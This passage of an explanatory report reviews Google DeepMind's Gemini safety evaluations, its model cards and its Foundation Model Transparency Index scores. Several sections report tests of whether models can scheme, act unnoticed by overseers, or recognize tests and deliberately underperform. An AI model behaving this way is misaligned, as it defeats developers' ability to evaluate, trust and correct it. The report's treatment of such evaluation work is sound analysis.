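The gap for persuasion is surprising, since Phuong and colleagues had found it to be the most mature capability only two months earlier. By November 2025, harmful manipulation was one of four main risk areas in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), alongside CBRN, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Misalignment still had only what Google called an "exploratory approach". Google DeepMind introduced tracked levels in April 2026, according to a 2025 post that it later updated.

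Publishing thresholds hasn't fully settled how test results affect a release. Under the framework, Google DeepMind releases a model to outside users only if it finds the model's assessment against the critical levels acceptable. For Gemini 2.5, it also produced a *safety case*, a structured argument that the model could not scheme, or secretly work against its developers. Outside reviewers, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), could not tell whether Google had used this argument in deciding to release the model or had meant it only as research, partly because the framework called its levels for this risk "illustrative". The role of the situational-awareness tests was therefore still unclear to these reviewers two years after the pilot.

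### Where later Gemini models stand

Google concluded in *Gemini 2.5* that the Pro model had reached no critical level in any area the framework covered. But it had crossed the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level, so Google thought a later model might soon reach that level. This is a clear change from Gemini 1.0, whose best models could handle only entry-level challenges.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of 11 situational-awareness challenges and two of five stealth tests, which measure whether a model can act without its overseers noticing. This set of challenges was newer than the one used in 2024, so the scores can't be compared directly with the earlier results.

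On CBRN, Google found that no Gemini model at the time "consistently or completely enables progress through key bottleneck stages". This conclusion is more useful than the one from 2024 because it concerns the steps that are hardest for an attacker. It doesn't rule out that a model could help with some of those steps some of the time.

Outside evidence suggests that Gemini's knowledge of biology has since grown a great deal. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was the first model it had evaluated to outscore every human expert who took its virology test. The test covers laboratory methods with both peaceful and harmful uses and excludes overtly hazardous material. A high score makes it much harder to argue that a model is safe because it knows too little, though it doesn't show that the model could guide a novice through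 a real attack.

The CBRN assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) takes up about 12 pages, compared with one table row for Gemini 1.0. It includes independent outside testing and a section on whether the model recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms. If a model can tell when it is being tested, a low score is not enough to show that it lacks an ability. This was a smaller worry in 2024, when the models usually failed to notice even opportunities that would have helped them.

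Google DeepMind also assessed Argon's effect on AI research, which the 2024 table did not cover as a separate area. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

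## The model card, the transparency ratings and Google's later reporting

The revised version of *Gemini* has a model card for Ultra in appendix 10.1. Google kept such cards internal at launch, so publishing one was a step forward. But someone who read only the card would learn very little about how well or how safely the model works.

### The Gemini Ultra model card

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted each card to list the model's intended uses, warn against unsuitable ones, and break down test results by characteristics such as age or skin type, because a good average can hide bad performance for some people. A face-recognition system, for example, could be 95% accurate overall but much less accurate for one group.

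Google's card has seven parts:

| Part of the card | What Google put in it |
|---|---|
| Model summary | Transformer architecture; room for about 32,000 tokens (pieces of text or other data) at a time; takes text, images, audio and video; produces text |
| Usage | Research on language models and a building block for products, with a warning about safety checks |
| Implementation | Types of chip and software; computing power "Not reported" |
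| Model characteristics | How training started; "Model Stats" are "Not reported" |
| Data overview | Kinds of training data, names of some tests, and how Google collected post-training data |
| Evaluation results | References to other sections |
| Usage and limitations | References to the safety section and a second warning |

Of the 18 entries in these parts, two read "Not reported" and five contain little more than a reference to another section. Those five cover benchmarks, results, sensitive uses, known limitations and ethical risks, which a cautious buyer would look up first. The card contains no test scores, either overall or for different groups of people.

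The model card doesn't work as a summary, because a reader has to go through the long report to find the results. In Google's defense, the card is an appendix to that report, and copying the results into it would have repeated them.

"Model Stats" would normally include the number of parameters, which Google also left out of the main text. Computing power matters to outsiders because it roughly indicates a model's scale. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses it as one sign that a model may pose a systemic risk.

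Some entries also fit poorly with the rest of the report. The card lists text as the only output, but Google writes in the main text that Gemini models can also produce images. It lists two generations of Google's chips, TPUv4 and TPUv5e, but the training section mentions only TPUv4 for Ultra. Google may have used different chips for post-training, for example, or turned off image output in a product. The card covers both the developer models and the chatbot models built on Ultra, so it's hard to tell which an entry describes.

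In the most important warning, under "Known Caveats", Google writes that nobody should put Gemini into a general-purpose service or a specific application "without a prior assessment and mitigation of the safety and fairness concerns" that the use raises. This is sensible because a company building a homework helper for children faces different risks from one building a tool for lawyers, and Google can't test for every use.

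The warning also leaves much of the work to the customer, who needs information to do it. The homework company would want to know how often Ultra produces sexual content or encourages self-harm when its filters are off. Google had measured policy violations without filters but didn't publish the rates, so the company would have to start its own testing almost from scratch. The card also doesn't name any uses to avoid, although Mitchell and colleagues had included a place for them.

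### How the transparency index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a more systematic picture of what Google disclosed. It rates companies that develop foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, mostly concerning its flagship model, with one point for each "yes".

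*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) covered Gemini 1.0. Its 32 "upstream" questions concerned what goes into a model, such as data, human labor and computing power. Another 33 concerned the model itself, including its risks, and 35 concerned its distribution and use. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed about 85% of the time. They resolved disagreements by discussion, and the companies could then contest their scores.

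Wladawsky-Berger (2024) gives the October 2023 scores by model, with PaLM 2 as Google's entry. The table also includes the December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

| Edition | Google's model | Google | OpenAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | PaLM 2 | 40 | 48 | 37 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra API | 47 | 49 | 58 |
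| December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 35 | 41 |

Google's score rose between 2023 and 2024, but it went from slightly above average to 11 points below average. Only Amazon and the startup Adept scored lower among the 14 developers in the 2024 edition.

The researchers used the same questions in 2023 and 2024, but in 2023 they searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, so much of the industry's 21-point rise came from disclosures made at the researchers' request.

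The change could also lower a score. In 2023 the researchers sometimes found an answer in a company's documents that the company hadn't considered good enough. In 2024 they accepted the company's submission as given, and a missing answer earned no points. So Google's seven-point rise isn't a reliable measure of how much more it published about Gemini than about PaLM 2.

### Where Gemini's 47 points came from

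Bommasani and colleagues published percentages for 13 of the larger areas. The number of questions in each area is in brackets.

| Area | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | GPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (10) | 0% | 20% | 34% |
| Data labor (7) | 29% | 14% | 50% |
| Computing power (7) | 14% | 14% | 51% |
| Training methods (4) | 75% | 50% | 79% |
| Model basics (6) | 83% | 50% | 89% |
| Access to the model (3) | 67% | 67% | 81% |
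| Capabilities (5) | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| Risks (7) | 43% | 57% | 47% |
| Safety measures (5) | 40% | 60% | 31% |
| Distribution (7) | 57% | 71% | 77% |
| Usage policy (5) | 100% | 80% | 76% |
| User feedback (3) | 67% | 33% | 60% |
| Impact on society (7) | 29% | 14% | 15% |

Google's upstream percentages correspond to two points for data labor, one for computing power and three for training methods. Google appears to have earned no points on the other upstream questions, for a total of six out of 32. The average developer earned almost 15.

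That gap of about nine points accounts for most of Google's 11-point shortfall. Google earned 41 of its 47 points on the other 68 questions, only slightly below the average for those questions. It disclosed a fair amount about what Gemini could do and how people were allowed to use it, but very little about what went into making it.

Google scored zero on training data for Gemini, down from two points for PaLM 2. The change in method could account for part of the drop. But the training-data section of *Gemini* is short and gives neither the amount of data nor any named sources, so a low score is fair.

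Google scored close to average on risks and safety measures. It earned three of seven points for risks, one more than for PaLM 2, and two of five for safety measures, the same as for PaLM 2. These scores seem low given how much Google had just expanded its safety section. The reason is probably the yes-or-no scoring, which gives no credit for detail that falls short of a requirement or goes beyond it.

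Companies across the industry were much more willing to list risks than to publish measurements of them, a pattern hidden by the averages for risks. Twelve of the 14 developers described risks, but only eight demonstrated them. Only five had evaluated unintentional harms, such as bias, and only four had evaluated intentional ones, such as disinformation. Google's revised safety section fits this pattern.

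### How vague answers lose points

Google writes in *Gemini* that it filtered the training data "to remove harmful content based on our policies". It doesn't explain how the filter worked, how much it removed or how often it made mistakes. A reader can't tell whether Google used a list of banned words, which might delete medical pages about breast cancer, or a trained classifier that can consider context. The index therefore gave no credit for this description of the filtering.

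Google went into more detail about Gemini 2.5 but lost the point for technique again. The *Google Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which helps run the index, contains Google's 2025 answers and the scorers' reasons. Google said it removed duplicates, filtered for safety and filtered for quality. It earned a point for explaining the purpose of these methods but none for explaining how it carried them out. It could have earned that point by saying, for example, that it matched images against a database of known child-abuse material.

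Another case is pay for data workers, the people who write and rate training examples. Google pointed to guidelines it had helped develop, under which AI companies should pay all workers above the "local living wage". The index calls for the pay in an actual currency, the countries where at least a quarter of the workers live, and the protections they have. Google's answer contained none of this. It described good practice in general without stating what the people who worked on Gemini had earned.

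The scorers were right to reject this answer. A living wage varies a lot between countries, and organizations calculate it differently, so an outsider couldn't check whether Google had paid one without an hourly rate and a country.

### Disclosure and safety

The main criticism of the index is that it measures disclosure, not safety. A company that publishes a careful test showing that its model often helps with dangerous requests would score higher than a company that has a much safer model but publishes nothing. Gemini's 47 points therefore don't show whether Ultra was safe to release.

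Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that "transparency is not a panacea" and list several ways it can fail. Companies may disclose bad practices without changing them, publish harmless facts to distract from more important ones, or try to raise their scores instead of providing useful information. The researchers reply that disclosure helps when outside experts, auditors and affected communities can act on it. They also think the index itself puts pressure on companies, citing the new information that all 14 developers released in 2024.

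This is a good argument for having an index, but not for treating the total score as a grade for responsibility. Every question counts equally, so a company earns as much for naming the owner of the chips as for publishing an evaluation of intentional harm. The researchers also admit they were generous, usually rounding half-points up, and they sometimes gave a company a point for stating openly that it didn't share something. In 2024 each company chose its own flagship model, so it could have picked one it had documented unusually well. The scores for separate areas are more useful than the total because they show what is missing.

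### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google later began publishing model cards separately from technical reports. This should help readers, because a card can come out quickly and be read on its own, while a longer report takes months. In 2025, however, Google published both late.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card. The card followed in mid-April and the full technical report in June. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes the two documents as "significantly delayed" and notes that British lawmakers questioned whether Google had kept its public commitments. In August, 60 of the lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking promises it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

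Google said that it uses experimental releases to collect feedback before the full launch, and that the documentation would follow at that launch. This defense has some merit, because a developer may still be changing the model, and a card for an early checkpoint can soon be out of date. But the public was already using Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a developer can delay its safety documents by calling a release experimental, a promise to publish them with each major model means very little. Google could have published a short provisional card on the first day and revised it later.

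The delay is also, in one respect, a step back from Gemini 1.0, whose technical report came out on launch day. In 2025 the public could use the model for weeks before Google published even a short model card.

### Google's 2025 score and its reasons for withholding information

Google's score of 41 in December 2025 was six points lower than its score for Gemini 1.0, but the two aren't directly comparable because Wan and colleagues changed many of the questions and made several of them stricter.

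In 2024 Gemini earned five of the six transparency points for model basics, and the missing one was probably for its size. In 2025 a single question covered inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture, and a company had to disclose them all to earn the point. Google answered "Yes" and pointed to the model card, but the card didn't give the size or the components, so the scorers didn't award the point. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave no points in the entire section on model information to Google, Amazon, OpenAI and three other companies.

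Google does deserve credit for taking part. Only seven of the 23 companies that the researchers contacted submitted their own reports, down from 14 of 19 in 2024, and Google was one of them. (Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues note that they had finalized the scores before then.)

The upstream questions remained Google's weak point. It earned eight of 34 points there, counting the scores that Stanford CRFM published with its answers. Google also explained some of its refusals, which makes it possible to judge them:

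| Information withheld | Google's reason |
|---|---|
| Main sources of public training data | Attackers could use the details to corrupt the data or extract private information |
| Computing power used for training | Competitors could learn about its methods, and attackers might find weaknesses |
| Cost of the model | It would expose research investments and product plans |
| Energy used for training | Precise and consistent measurement isn't yet feasible |
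| Amount of data and mix of languages | None given |

The argument for keeping data sources secret is serious, because an attacker who knows that a model learns from a certain website can plant text there before the next training run. But this is much less of a reason to hide the total amount of data or the share that is in English. Google gave no reason for withholding those.

Google's argument against disclosing how much computing power it used is weaker than it looks. Google worries about what people could work out by combining that number with the parameter count, the architecture and a summary of the data. But it doesn't publish the parameter count and says little about the data, so the computing figure alone would reveal less. The index also asks for the amount to only one significant figure, which would hide most of the detail.

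The argument about energy is the least convincing. The index accepts estimates to one significant figure, so Google didn't need a precise measurement. In 2024, Writer, a much smaller company, reported 812 megawatt-hours for its model.

IBM scored 95 in 2025, so a large company can answer nearly all the questions. The comparison is slightly unfair, because IBM sells mainly to businesses, which often ask for this information, and IBM has less to lose from revealing how it trains a model. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest AI companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle, which fits that explanation.

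### What Google publishes now

Google now reports on its models in several documents. A model card gives the basic facts, a technical report may cover training and performance, and a separate safety report, like those for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, covers dangerous capabilities.

The safety reports give readers much more to check than the single table of findings for Gemini 1.0. However, readers have to find and compare separate documents, and any of them can come out after the model, as happened in 2025.

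Google has made much slower progress in disclosing how it makes its models. In its 2025 answers, it still withheld the size of Gemini 2.5 and the amount of training data and computing power used, as it had for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026) lists training data, computing power and the effects of models after release among the subjects on which AI companies disclose least.
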